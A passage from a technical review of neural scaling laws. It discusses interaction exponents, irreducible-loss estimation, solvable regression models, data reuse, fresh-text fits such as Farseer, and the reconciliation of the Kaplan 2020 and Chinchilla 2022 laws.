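If no text repeats, T equals U. When k is 1 the law is additive, and when k is below 1 model size and amount of text interact as they do in the 2020 law. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on a grid of 134 runs trained for the study. For runs beyond that grid in both model size and amount of text, the average error was 5.2% with the additive law and 0.7% with k fitted. On Farseer the improvement was slight, from 2.5% to 2.3%, though the errors for larger models alone and for more text alone fell by more than half.

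The evidence for an interaction is mixed. On a grid of code-trained models and on the original Chinchilla measurements, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the new law predicted about as well as the additive one. Videau and colleagues attribute part of this difference to training recipes, since badly tuned learning rates and batch sizes can weaken the measured interaction. That is plausible, but it means the strength of the interaction for any new recipe is unknown until someone trains a grid of models with it.

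The choice affects the exponent as well as the forecast. In their law, the excess loss L − E falls with slope kα × u/(u + v), where u and v are now the two terms inside the bracket. This is the 2020 formula with kα in place of α_N. On their own grid, α was 0.73 and k was 0.31, so the infinite-data exponent is about 0.23, compared with 0.34 for the additive law fitted to the same runs.

### Why one dataset size cannot find the floor

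Even if the additive law were exactly right, a sweep on one corpus could not measure the irreducible loss E, because the runs determine the sum E + B/U^β but not its two terms. A fitted floor of 2.16 could be all entropy, or 1.82 of entropy plus 0.34 of loss from the finite corpus, and the curve through the runs would be the same.

Each corpus gives one floor, so three corpora are enough in principle to find the three unknowns, E, B and β. With the constants above, the floors for 220 million, 2.2 billion and 22 billion tokens are 3.67, 2.61 and 2.16. The gaps between them are 1.06 and 0.45, so each tenfold increase in text divides the gap by 2.33. That ratio is 10^β, which gives β = 0.367. If the gaps keep shrinking at this rate, the remaining ones add up to 0.34, so E = 2.16 − 0.34 = 1.82.

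The estimate of E is sensitive to small errors in the floors. An error of 0.02 nats in the floor for 22 billion tokens, about the variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between random seeds, moves the estimate by 0.06. More corpora and a wider range of sizes would reduce the error, but the estimate would still depend on the assumed law. From their own grid of runs, Videau and colleagues estimated E as 1.75 with the additive law and 1.14 with theirs. They explain that none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determined the total loss but not how much of it was a permanent floor.

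Kricheli and colleagues likewise judge that varying model size alone is not enough to fit a law in both model size and amount of text. Of the 24 published designs they screened, 13 had too small a spread of tokens-per-parameter ratios to separate the size constant A from the data constant B reliably. Most of the 13 fell short of the required spread by less than a factor of four. In those cases they consider the split between A and B weakly determined, but they don't consider the fit useless.

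The data term is also ambiguous. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the additive law does not distinguish the total number of examples a model has seen from the number of unique ones. In a single pass, a bigger corpus also means more training steps, so a fit to single-pass runs combines the loss from scarce text and the loss from short training in one term. Only runs that repeat text can separate them. Bryant and Liu also object that the additive loss levels off at E + B/U^β as models grow, because they expect a large enough model to overfit and do worse.

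*Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) describes models trained to fill in hidden measurements of gene activity in individual cells. In a sweep over model size on 200,000 cells, the loss flattened at around 10 million parameters, and the fitted floor corresponded to about 2.3 bits of uncertainty per hidden gene. The study attributes this floor to biological noise, technical noise and information lost in preprocessing, and warns that the figure is specific to its task. The floor may also partly reflect the limited amount of data. The study's sweep over dataset size doesn't settle this, because it held the number of training steps fixed and the loss did not fall steadily as cells were added.

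### Flattening in measured sweeps

The clearest measurements of an exponent that changes with the dataset come from outside language. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) trained networks to estimate the physical parameters used to simulate images of a magnetic material, two twisted layers of chromium triiodide. The three targets were the twist angle between the layers, the strength J of the magnetic coupling within a layer, and the anisotropy D, which measures how strongly the magnetism tends to point out of the plane. The networks had about 80,000 to 10 million parameters, and the training sets held 224 to 114,688 examples. For each combination, they trained about 20 networks from different random starts and took the geometric mean of the test errors, because a few of the smallest networks failed badly.

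They fitted a pure power law in model size, with no floor, separately for each dataset size. For J, the exponent rose from 0.22 on the smallest training set to 0.99 on the largest one they included, gaining about 0.35 with each tenfold increase in data. On small sets, the error levelled off among the larger networks and in two cases turned slightly upward. The 2020 formula predicts this pattern, with a shallow average slope when data are scarce and a steeper one as they become plentiful. The joint law also implies that the exponent should eventually stop rising, at its infinite-data value. The exponent for J was still rising, so even 0.99 may be an apparent exponent rather than the infinite-data one.

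The results differed for the other two targets. The exponent for the anisotropy moved only between 0.18 and 0.43, with no clear trend. The error for the twist angle fell as networks grew, but too irregularly to fit a power law. The images and architectures were the same for all three targets, so the effect of dataset size on the slope evidently depends on what the network has to learn. Čadež and Kim left the two largest training sets out of the exponent fits because those results did not follow a power law. They suspect that some of the errors had reached the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

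An entropy floor probably doesn't explain the flattening in J, because the simulated images contain no thermal noise. Unfinished training is harder to rule out. Every network trained for up to 200 passes over its data, so those with small training sets took far fewer steps. Part of the rise in the exponent could come from the extra steps rather than the extra examples.

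## Infinite and finite data in models that can be solved exactly

In linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of input features, theorists can calculate the expected squared error while varying the number of parameters N, unique examples U and passes R independently. They can therefore separate the effect of extra examples from that of extra training steps.

### Where the exponent comes from

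A dataset's spectrum is the list of its variances along independent directions, ranked from largest to smallest. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) plotted spectra for small colour photographs and for Wikipedia text converted to numbers by GPT-2's embedding table. In both, the i-th largest variance was roughly proportional to 1/i^(1+α) over a few orders of magnitude.

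Suppose the output depends on every direction, and a model with N parameters captures the N largest. With unlimited data, its loss is the variance it misses:

L(N) ∝ Σ 1/i^(1+α) over all i > N ≈ 1 / (α N^α)

The loss is a power law in N because the spectrum is a power law in i, which always leaves a little more variance to capture. When Maloney and colleagues repeated the calculation with equal variance in every direction, the power law disappeared.

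A geometric argument also gives a power law. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, and that a model with N parameters divides it into about N regions and predicts separately in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. They tested this by training one network on answers generated by another, which let them choose d and produce as much data as they liked. The exponents closely matched 4/d. On standard image datasets the relationship was less clear.

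### Four regimes

Bahri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scaling, each of which occurs in both model size and data. In resolution-limited scaling, one resource is effectively infinite, and the loss falls as the other grows because the model can resolve finer detail. In variance-limited scaling, one resource is fixed and the other is plentiful, so the loss is already close to its limiting value.

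| Regime | Condition | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution-limited in model size | N far below U | Loss falls as N^−α |
| Resolution-limited in data | U far below N | Loss falls as U^−α |
| Variance-limited in data | N fixed, U far above N | Gap to the infinite-data loss falls as 1/U |
| Variance-limited in model size | U fixed, N far above U | Gap to the infinite-model loss falls as 1/width in deep networks, 1/N in linear models |

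The infinite-data exponent α_N belongs to the resolution-limited regime in model size, and its leading correction comes from the variance-limited regime in data. This is because sample variance shrinks in proportion to 1/U, the same reason Kaplan and colleagues gave for their joint law. The argument applies if the trained model depends smoothly on its data.

Bahri and colleagues measured this gap in small deep networks of about a thousand parameters, trained on far more examples than parameters. The exponent was close to 1 across several datasets and architectures, with both squared error and cross-entropy. This supports the form of the 2020 joint law, but only partly, because these runs used the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models train on small batches. Bahri and colleagues expect the result to hold for small batches too, but did not prove it.

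The joint law agrees less well with the theory at the opposite extreme. With U fixed and N growing, it implies a gap that falls as N^−0.74. In a deep network of fixed depth, width grows roughly as the square root of N, so the theory predicts a gap that falls as N^−0.5. The principle behind the joint law covered only its dependence on data, and its behaviour for very large models follows from the fitted exponents.

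### One formula for model size and data

Maloney and colleagues built a model that spans these regimes. Each example has M hidden features whose variances follow the power-law spectrum, and the correct output is a random weighted sum of all of them. The trained model receives only N random mixtures of the hidden features and fits one weight to each. M is much larger than both N and U, so there is always more to learn. Training includes a ridge penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting.

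With the best penalty for each case, simulated losses followed

L(N, U) = L_0 (1/N + 1/U)^α

This is the 2020 joint law with the same exponent and constant for model size and data. Maloney and colleagues fitted it to simulations because they could solve the model exactly only without the penalty.

When N is far below U, the 1/U term hardly matters and the loss is a pure power law, L_0/N^α. Dividing the full formula by this infinite-data loss gives (1 + N/U)^α, or about 1 + αN/U when data are plentiful. That is the 1/U correction. The slope in a fixed-data sweep is

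apparent exponent = α / (1 + N/U)

The slope falls gradually as the number of examples per parameter falls, with no sharp boundary between infinite and finite data. It is 99% of α with a hundred examples per parameter, 91% with ten, 50% with one (N = U) and 9% with a tenth of an example.

The number of hidden features, M, can bend the line the other way. As N approaches M, the model has little left to learn, and with unlimited data the loss becomes L_0 (1/N^α − 1/M^α). This falls faster than a power law, so the apparent exponent rises above α. Maloney and colleagues suggest fitting this formula to language models to estimate M for text. The 2020 law has no such term but fits well, which they take as a sign that language models are still far from that limit.

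### The peak where parameters equal examples

Without the ridge penalty, the exact solution is very different near N = U. While M is much larger than both, the loss is

L = L_0 N^−α / (1 − N/U) when N is below U

L = L_0 U^−α / (1 − U/N) when N is above U

Both expressions grow without limit as N approaches U. The table takes α = 1 and gives losses in units of L_0/U.

| N / U | Unlimited data | Finite data, best penalty | Finite data, no penalty |
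|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The fall, rise and second fall in the last column is double descent. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains it by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve. With fewer coefficients than samples, the polynomial cannot fit all the noise. When the numbers are equal, only one polynomial passes through every sample, and it may swing wildly between them. With more coefficients than samples, many polynomials fit perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. In the paper's example, that polynomial fits most of the data with low-degree terms and uses high-degree terms sparingly to fit the noise.

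The peak in Maloney and colleagues' model appears even when the training outputs contain no noise, because the random mixtures are themselves a noisy view of the hidden features. The best ridge penalty removes the peak completely and has little effect far from it. Maloney and colleagues therefore consider double descent an artefact of poor regularisation near N = U.

Regularisation also affects the slope well before the peak. Without the penalty, the apparent exponent reaches zero at N = αU/(1 + α), which for α = 0.1 is one parameter per eleven examples. Beyond that point, larger models do worse until the peak. The extra loss from finite data also starts out at N/U instead of αN/U, which is ten times larger for α = 0.1. A sweep without regularisation would therefore depart from the power law much earlier, and a line fitted across the peak would give a meaningless exponent. Maloney and colleagues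 treat the ridge penalty as a stand-in for early stopping. If that is right, the 2020 fit, which used early stopping, should resemble the smooth column of the table.

### When repeated passes replace fresh data

The formulas so far describe models trained to convergence. A model that sees each example only once may still be far from convergence, and further passes over the same data can then lower its loss.

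Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, worked out when this happens for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch. Two powers describe the problem. The variance of the i-th direction falls as i^−a, and its contribution to the output falls as i^−b. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss above the noise floor after one pass is

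N^−(b−1) + U^−(b−1)/a

If a is larger than b, the output depends heavily on directions in which the input varies little, and gradient descent learns those slowly. Lin and colleagues proved that in this case the number of processed examples, T = R × U, can replace U in the formula until T reaches about U^(a/b). Repeated examples are therefore as useful as new ones for about U^(a/b − 1) passes.

For example, with a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million examples, about 100 passes are useful. They lower the data term from 0.032 to 0.010, the same value that one pass over 100 million examples would give. In simulations with these values of a and b, the measured data exponents were close to the predicted 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for many.

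Reusing data does not change the size term, so extra passes leave the infinite-data exponent b − 1 unchanged but make it visible over a wider range of model sizes. In the example, the size term dominates up to about 1,000 parameters with one pass and about 10,000 with many. A sweep that stops after one pass could therefore flatten early even though the models could learn more from the same examples.

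Reuse stops helping because each pass also fits more of the noise. The loss from noise is proportional to the number of fitted directions divided by U. The number of fitted directions grows with the number of steps, up to a maximum of N. Once T passes U^(a/b), further steps add more loss from noise than they remove elsewhere. If a small model trains long enough to fit all N directions, its loss from noise is about N/U, which is again a 1/U correction.

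If b lies between a and a + 1, reusing data does not improve the rate. The output then depends mainly on high-variance directions, and a single pass with a well-chosen step size already achieves the best rate that Lin and colleagues found for many passes.

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) define the effective reuse rate as how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match R passes over the original. In a regression with a fixed number of features, all with appreciable variance, the rate is about R while R is well below log U, then levels off at a value proportional to log U. When feature frequencies fall as a power of rank, as word frequencies do, the rate levels off at a power of U instead.

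They checked the prediction on a language model with 300 million parameters, trained for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They recorded the number of passes at which reused text was worth only 75% as much as the same amount of fresh text. This number was about five for one billion tokens and rose with the logarithm of dataset size, but by fewer than two passes across the tenfold range.

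The result may also depend on the training recipe. The theory and the main experiments use a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower the rate during training. Yan and colleagues calculate that in the fixed-feature regression, a falling rate lets one pass over the data come within a constant factor of the best possible loss. The effective reuse rate then cannot grow without limit as the dataset grows, so the logarithm in their formula comes from the constant learning rate.

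Most theory of data reuse concerns linear regression, but *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies a single-index model, in which the output is a nonlinear function of one unknown direction in the input. In this model, gradient descent that uses every example at each step needs less data than one-pass SGD. Earlier proofs covered only two passes over the data, and the paper argues that explaining this gain requires following training over an ever-growing number of passes.

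### What carries over to transformers

Linear regression on fixed features reproduces the general shape of the curves, with a power law when data is plentiful and a plateau when it is scarce, so neither requires anything special about transformers. The distinction between unfinished training and noisy data is probably useful for language models too. Lin and colleagues' one-pass result has the same form as the Chinchilla law, with a floor, a size term and a data term that falls as a fractional power. In their model, the data term comes mostly from training that ended too soon, whereas the 1/U correction comes from the noise in a finite sample. This may be why the Chinchilla law, fitted to single-pass runs, lacks the 1/U correction in the 2020 joint law, which describes runs that continued until test loss stopped falling. The comparison is only suggestive, because the regression results determine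 each term only up to a constant factor.

The numerical details transfer poorly to language models. Maloney and colleagues' formula is symmetric in N and U, so both have the same exponent, while the 2020 fit found clearly different exponents for model size and data. Barkeshli and colleagues refit the Chinchilla measurements and found nearly equal exponents, so the mismatch depends partly on which empirical law the formula is compared with.

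The solvable model and the 2020 joint law also differ on when data become scarce. In the solvable model, the slope halves at one example per parameter. In the joint law, it halves at about three tokens per parameter with 22 billion training tokens and at about sixteen with 220 million. For a model with one billion parameters trained on all of WebText2, finite data raises the loss by about 0.3% under the solvable formula with an exponent of 0.076, and by 2.1% under the joint law. There is little reason to expect the ratios to agree, because neighbouring tokens are not independent examples, so developers can't use the theory to work out how much text is enough.

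Transformers also learn their own features. Lavie and colleagues explain that the regression results apply almost unchanged to extremely wide networks whose parameters barely move during training, but practical networks are often far from this limit. Networks that adapt their features to the task can make much better use of the data.

Maloney and colleagues found a related weakness in their own synthetic data. When they passed the data through a layer of random nonlinear features, the loss stopped falling once the number of examples exceeded the number of original input features. On images of handwritten sevens and nines, the loss kept falling beyond that point. Real images evidently contain structure that the synthetic data lack and that nonlinear features can extract.

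## Fitting the law on text that is never reused

Language models come closest to the unlimited data of the solvable models when they train only on fresh text, which prevents the overfitting that repetition causes. Two groups at Chinese technology companies have fitted scaling laws that treat all training text as new. Su and colleagues, at Meituan, kept the 2020 formula and re-estimated its constants. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), Li, Zheng and colleagues, mostly from StepFun, built a new formula from a much larger set of runs.

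### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Besides banning the reuse of text, Su and colleagues set two conditions. The model must be a standard transformer with no obvious bottleneck, such as too few attention heads. The text must also be evenly shuffled across the run, because easier text at the end would lower the loss even if the model had not improved.

They then train models of several sizes until the loss stops improving, using the same settings for every size. Each finished model gives one point on a log-log plot of loss against size, and linear regression on these points gives the two constants. They found that seven models were enough for an accurate estimate.

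On C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, they trained ten models of up to 60 million parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.076, the same as in 2020. N_c was 1.5 × 10¹⁴, which puts the converged loss about 4% higher than the original fit does. They suggest the constants are close because both corpora consist of crawled web text. The agreement is weak evidence about the effect of reusing text, because WebText2 was ample for models this small.

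The forecasts for larger models are a harder test. For a model of two billion parameters on C4, the constants imply a converged loss of 2.35 nats. For a 33-billion-parameter model, Su and colleagues estimated new constants from ten more small models, using a three-trillion-token mixture of English, Chinese and code. In both cases they found that the whole predicted loss curve closely matched the actual one. On code, the 33-billion forecast became accurate after about 200,000 steps. They attribute the earlier errors to the learning-rate warm-up and the length of the extrapolation. On Chinese text of a kind that was rare in training, the actual losses fluctuated considerably but ended near the predictions.

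Su and colleagues show this agreement as plotted curves and don't quantify the error. If the true exponent differed from the fitted one by 0.005, the forecast would be off by 1.8% at two billion parameters and 3.2% at 33 billion. Errors of that size are hard to see on a plot that also shows the steep early part of training. The forecasts are therefore evidence against a sharp bend in the line, but not against a slow drift in its slope.

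### The price of a single pass

Training to convergence is harder when text is never reused. Su and colleagues also re-estimated the 2020 term for unfinished training. Their C4 constants can be used to estimate how much fresh text a model needs to come within 2% of its converged loss in one pass, at their batch size of about 500,000 tokens. The last column gives the 2020 rule for avoiding overfitting, 5,000 × N^0.74, which allows text to be reused.

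| Parameters | Converged loss | Fresh tokens for one pass | Unique tokens under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.18 | 68 billion | 0.14 billion |
| 60 million | 3.06 | 190 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 2 billion | 2.35 | 730 billion | 38 billion |

Training in one pass needs about 20 to 500 times more text than the rule gives, because the model takes every training step on new tokens. If the small models had all stopped after 100 billion fresh tokens, the smallest would have ended 1.5% above its converged loss and the 60-million-parameter model 3.1% above. Even though no token was repeated, a line through those two points would give the wrong exponent, 0.072, and put the converged loss of the two-billion-parameter model 0.10 nats too high.

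The common settings are another possible source of error. Su and colleagues consider extensive tuning unnecessary because they found that reasonable settings change the speed of training but not the converged loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tuned models of 4 to 34 million parameters by random search and fitted a law to the best runs. They saw no law with 4 or 16 configurations per size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Good settings were also rarer for small models. About 8% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28% did at 134 million.

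The two results are compatible if poor settings mainly slow training, because Lourie and colleagues trained on fixed amounts of text rather than to convergence. But few runs converge completely, so poor settings would raise the losses of the smallest models most, making the line too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic. Unfinished training of the larger models has the opposite effect, so the two errors could partly cancel and leave a plausible exponent.

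Unique tokens may also carry little new information. In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meituan trained over 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters. The standard law's average prediction error grew from 0.8% for runs of 5 billion tokens to 2.5% for runs of 500 billion, where actual losses were higher than predicted. They attribute this to redundant text and too many tokens per parameter. Redundancy is a plausible cause, since near-duplicates behave somewhat like repeated text. However, their main corpus, the Pile, is about 800 gigabytes, or roughly 200 billion tokens. If the 500-billion-token runs used it, they must have trained on some text more than once.

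### When training and test loss stay together

Su and colleagues treat data as relatively infinite when training and test loss stay together. This test can reveal a shortage of data only in a run that repeats its text, and in such a run the gap between the two losses is larger than the harm the shortage does. Anyone who used the gap to measure how far the loss bends away from the fitted line would overcorrect the line or discard runs that lay close to it.

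Training and test loss can also differ because the test text differs from the training text, even without overfitting. Li and colleagues test their models on 30 million tokens of web pages, books and academic papers, which they filtered to a higher quality than the training mixture. This can produce a gap no matter how large the corpus is. Using the gap to detect overfitting requires held-out text from the same source as the training text, such as the 1% of C4 that Su and colleagues set aside.

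### Cancelling the floor

Li and colleagues tested whether extra text helps models of every size equally, as the 2022 law assumes. Their main grid has 337 runs. It covers 21 model sizes, from 0.2 to 6.4 billion parameters, each trained on 11 to 18 different amounts of text, between one billion and 512 billion tokens. In all, they trained about 1,000 models, using roughly three million GPU hours.

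They avoid having to guess the floor by subtracting one run from another. Suppose that, for a given model size, the loss is

L(N, U) = G(N) + B / U^β

where G(N) contains the irreducible loss and everything else that depends on model size alone. Now compare two runs of the same size, one with √2 times as much text as the other:

L(N, U) − L(N, √2 U) = B (1 − 2^(−β/2)) / U^β

G(N) cancels in the difference, which is a straight line in U with slope −β on log-log axes. The data exponent therefore no longer depends on a guess about the floor. But if β is 0.31, the difference is only about a tenth of the data term, so noise between runs matters much more. The measured differences nevertheless fell close to straight lines, with an average R² of 0.98.

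The slopes of those lines changed with model size. The published fit gives a data exponent of 0.42 at 200 million parameters, 0.31 at one billion and 0.21 at 6.4 billion. Halving the loss that comes from limited text therefore takes about 5 times as much text for the smallest model and about 28 times as much for the largest. The 2022 law has a single β, so it averages over these differences. Li and colleagues found that it underestimated the loss on small amounts of text and overestimated it on large ones.

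Their own law, which they call Farseer, lets all three parts vary with size:

L(N, U) = G(N) + B(N) / U^β(N)

Li and colleagues tried several simple functions for each part and kept the one with the smallest error, which was a stretched exponential, exp(aN^c + b), in every case. The full law has nine constants. They then forecast six runs outside the fitted grid, including one with 25.1 billion parameters, about four times the largest model in the fit. The average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the 2022 law, and the error for the 25.1-billion-parameter model was 0.47%.

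### Does the model-size exponent vary too?

As text grows without bound, Farseer's data term disappears and leaves G(N), which is the converged loss. With the published constants,

G(N) = exp(−0.021 × N^0.169 − 0.091)

This is not a power law, because its slope on log-log axes is 0.0035 × N^0.169, which gets steeper as N grows. Videau and colleagues refitted the same public grid with the additive 2022 law and with their coupled law, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k. The table gives the converged-loss slope that each set of constants implies for unlimited text.

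| Parameters | 2022 law | Coupled law | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3.8 billion | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Across largely the same runs, the slope falls, stays nearly constant or rises, depending on the formula. The 2022 law flattens because it has a substantial floor, while the other two have almost no floor or none at all.

Farseer's steepening slope is the least secure of the three. Subtracting one run's loss from another's gives the data exponent without a floor, but G(N) is what remains after removing an extrapolated data term from the loss. That extrapolation is long for the largest models, since the 6.4-billion-parameter model saw at most 14 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,800 for the smallest. Farseer's formula also has no floor, so it cannot hold indefinitely. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted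 Farseer to 117 runs on code, with an average error of 0.82%, compared with 1.03% for the 2022 law. It suggested that scaling may have no theoretical ceiling, but a slightly better fit over a limited range can't establish that.

Researchers also disagree about how well Farseer predicts. Videau and colleagues held out the largest models in the grid and measured an average error of 2.4% for Farseer, 1.5% for the 2022 law and 0.5% for their own. They may not have found Farseer's best constants, although they tried several optimisers, including Farseer's own procedure, without getting a substantially better fit. Li and colleagues had already reported that ordinary regression gave errors about ten times higher than their step-by-step method, even after more than 30,000 attempts from different starting points. A law this difficult to fit is less useful in practice, even if its best version is accurate.

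The coupled law also offers a simpler explanation for part of the changing data exponent. Its exponents are constant, but the slope measured by subtracting runs is

β × [1 − (1 − k) × v / (u + v)]

where u is the size term and v the data term. For a small model, u is a large share of the sum and the slope is closer to β. As the model grows, u shrinks and the slope moves towards kβ. With the constants from Farseer's grid (β = 0.39, k = 0.41), the measured slope near the middle of each model's range of text would fall from about 0.28 at 200 million parameters to 0.21 at 6.4 billion. That is the direction Li and colleagues found, though only about a third of the drop. Separate evidence for such an interaction comes from *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), in which the coupled law forecast a model of 1.7 billion parameters more accurately than the additive one.

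*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) defends constant exponents by refitting 235 of the original Chinchilla measurements. It finds that loss falls with width to the power 0.87, with depth to the power 0.97 and with text to the power 0.34, close to 1, 1 and 1/3. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, width and depth both increase as N^(1/3), so the model-size exponent above the floor would also be 1/3. The refit leaves out the runs with the least text, on the grounds that they had not trained long enough to reach the power law. That may be right, but the constant exponent is then a claim only about sufficiently trained models. Farseer's grid includes 6.4-billion-parameter models trained on as little as two billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. Such runs could account for some of the variation in its exponents.

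Fresh text prevents the overfitting that repetition causes, but a sweep on fresh text can still give a slope that changes with model size. Su and colleagues found a constant exponent of 0.076 by fitting a formula with no loss floor to models of at most 60 million parameters. Farseer's smallest model is more than three times that size, so the two studies measure the slope over size ranges that do not overlap.

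## Why the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws disagree

The best-known conflict between scaling laws is between two sets of runs that reused very different amounts of text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) made nearly six passes over WebText2 and obtained a model-size exponent of 0.076. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained almost entirely on fresh text and obtained 0.34. The laws also differ on how to use additional compute. Under the 2020 laws, the best use of ten times the compute is a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Under the 2022 law, model size and tokens should both grow by a factor of about 3.2. A shortage of text in the 2020 runs could in principle explain both disagreements, but the evidence points mostly to other causes.

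### The 2022 runs and their formula

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens from MassiveText, a mixture of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. They report that every run used less than one epoch of data, so they used the smoothed training loss to estimate test loss. This is valid only when each batch is new to the model.

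The claim needs one small correction. Wikipedia supplied 1% of the mixture, and it is so small that a run of 1.4 trillion tokens goes through it 3.4 times. At that rate a run starts to repeat Wikipedia after about 410 billion tokens, so only the very longest runs could have seen any text twice, and then only a hundredth of their tokens were affected. For practical purposes U and T are equal, and the formula needs only one of them:

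L(N, T) = E + A / N^α + B / T^β

The published fit is E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of text, the second term as the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the last term as the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Their runs did not converge, so the converged loss is an extrapolation, E + A/N^α, the limit as T grows without bound. Kaplan and colleagues came closer to measuring the converged loss by training small models for a very long time.

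*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. The first was to train each model size for several different lengths and find which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second was to vary model size at fixed compute, and the third was to minimise the fitted loss formula. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 paper. DeepMind then tested these results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on nearly every evaluation.

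### How the floor lowers the exponent

The exponents 0.34 and 0.076 describe different quantities. The 2022 exponent applies to the excess loss, L − E, and the 2020 exponent to the whole loss. A law with a floor therefore has a smaller slope when measured on the whole loss:

apparent exponent = α × (L − E) / L

The table gives this slope for the 2022 law with unlimited text, using the unrounded constants α = 0.3392 and E = 1.6934. The last column excludes embeddings from the parameter count, as the 2020 study did.

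| Parameters | Converged loss, all parameters counted | Slope, all parameters counted | Slope, embeddings left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.44 | 0.23 | 0.084 |
| 10 million | 3.41 | 0.17 | 0.100 |
| 100 million | 2.48 | 0.11 | 0.090 |
| 1 billion | 2.05 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 10 billion | 1.86 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

On a log-log plot, the 2022 law has a slope of 0.076, equal to the 2020 exponent, at about 400 million parameters. A straight line through its points at 100 million and 1.5 billion parameters, roughly the top of the 2020 range, has a slope of 0.078. So the two laws nearly agree on how fast loss falls between those sizes, even though the 2022 exponent is more than four times the 2020 exponent.

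Below 100 million parameters, the loss floor in the 2022 law does not fully explain the disagreement. On log-log axes, the 2022 curve steepens to a slope of 0.17 at 10 million parameters and 0.23 at 1 million, whereas the 2020 line keeps a slope of 0.076. A straight line through the 2022 law from 1 million to 1 billion parameters has a slope of 0.14, still almost twice the 2020 value.

Most of the remainder comes from the way the two studies counted parameters. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted the relationship between the two counts to the model shapes in the 2022 study:

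total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N counts all parameters except embeddings. If models keep their proportions as they grow, N rises with the cube of the width, but the embedding tables grow only in proportion to the width. The two are equal at about 10 million parameters each. Increasing N from 1 million to 10 million therefore raises the total only about 3.5 times, from 5.7 million to 20 million, and the loss falls correspondingly less for a given increase in N.

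With embeddings left out, the slope of the 2022 law stays between 0.057 and 0.100 from one million to one billion parameters, and a straight line over that range has a slope of 0.088. With the larger vocabulary of the 2020 models, that slope falls to 0.078. This is closer to the 2020 exponent of 0.076 than the method can justify, because the calculation extends the 2022 law well below the smallest models in its fit and ignores differences in text, tokenizer and training recipe. Still, a loss floor and a different way of counting parameters are enough to bring the 2022 exponent of 0.34 close to 0.076, even with unlimited text.

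Pearce and Song found the same effect in the laws that relate loss to compute. In the 2022 law, the excess loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.155, or 0.178 with refitted constants. They took the 2020 exponent as 0.057, slightly above the 0.050 in the published compute law. They generated artificial training curves from the 2022 law for 20 models spanning the 2020 sizes, left out the embeddings, and fitted a power law with no floor. The fitted exponent was 0.066 to 0.069. The fit was good over that range, which they suggest may be why Kaplan and colleagues chose the simpler formula.

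### Why the compute advice needs another explanation

The floor has no direct effect on how to divide a compute budget, because adding a constant to every model's loss doesn't change which model size is best. Raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power, as the 2020 joint law does, doesn't change the best size either, because the models keep the same ranking. Videau and colleagues make this point about their own law, which has both a floor and an outer power and gives the same formula for the best allocation as the 2022 law. But the fitted constants differ, and they calculate that the two laws' recommended tokens-per-parameter ratios differ by a factor of about 100 at the compute levels of the largest models.

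The best allocation is also hard to measure because loss changes slowly around it. With the 2022 constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.97 nats for Gopher's size and training length and 1.92 for Chinchilla's, a difference of only 0.05 even though Gopher is four times as large. A flaw in the training recipe that raises loss by a few hundredths of a nat more in short runs than in long ones can therefore shift the apparent optimum substantially.

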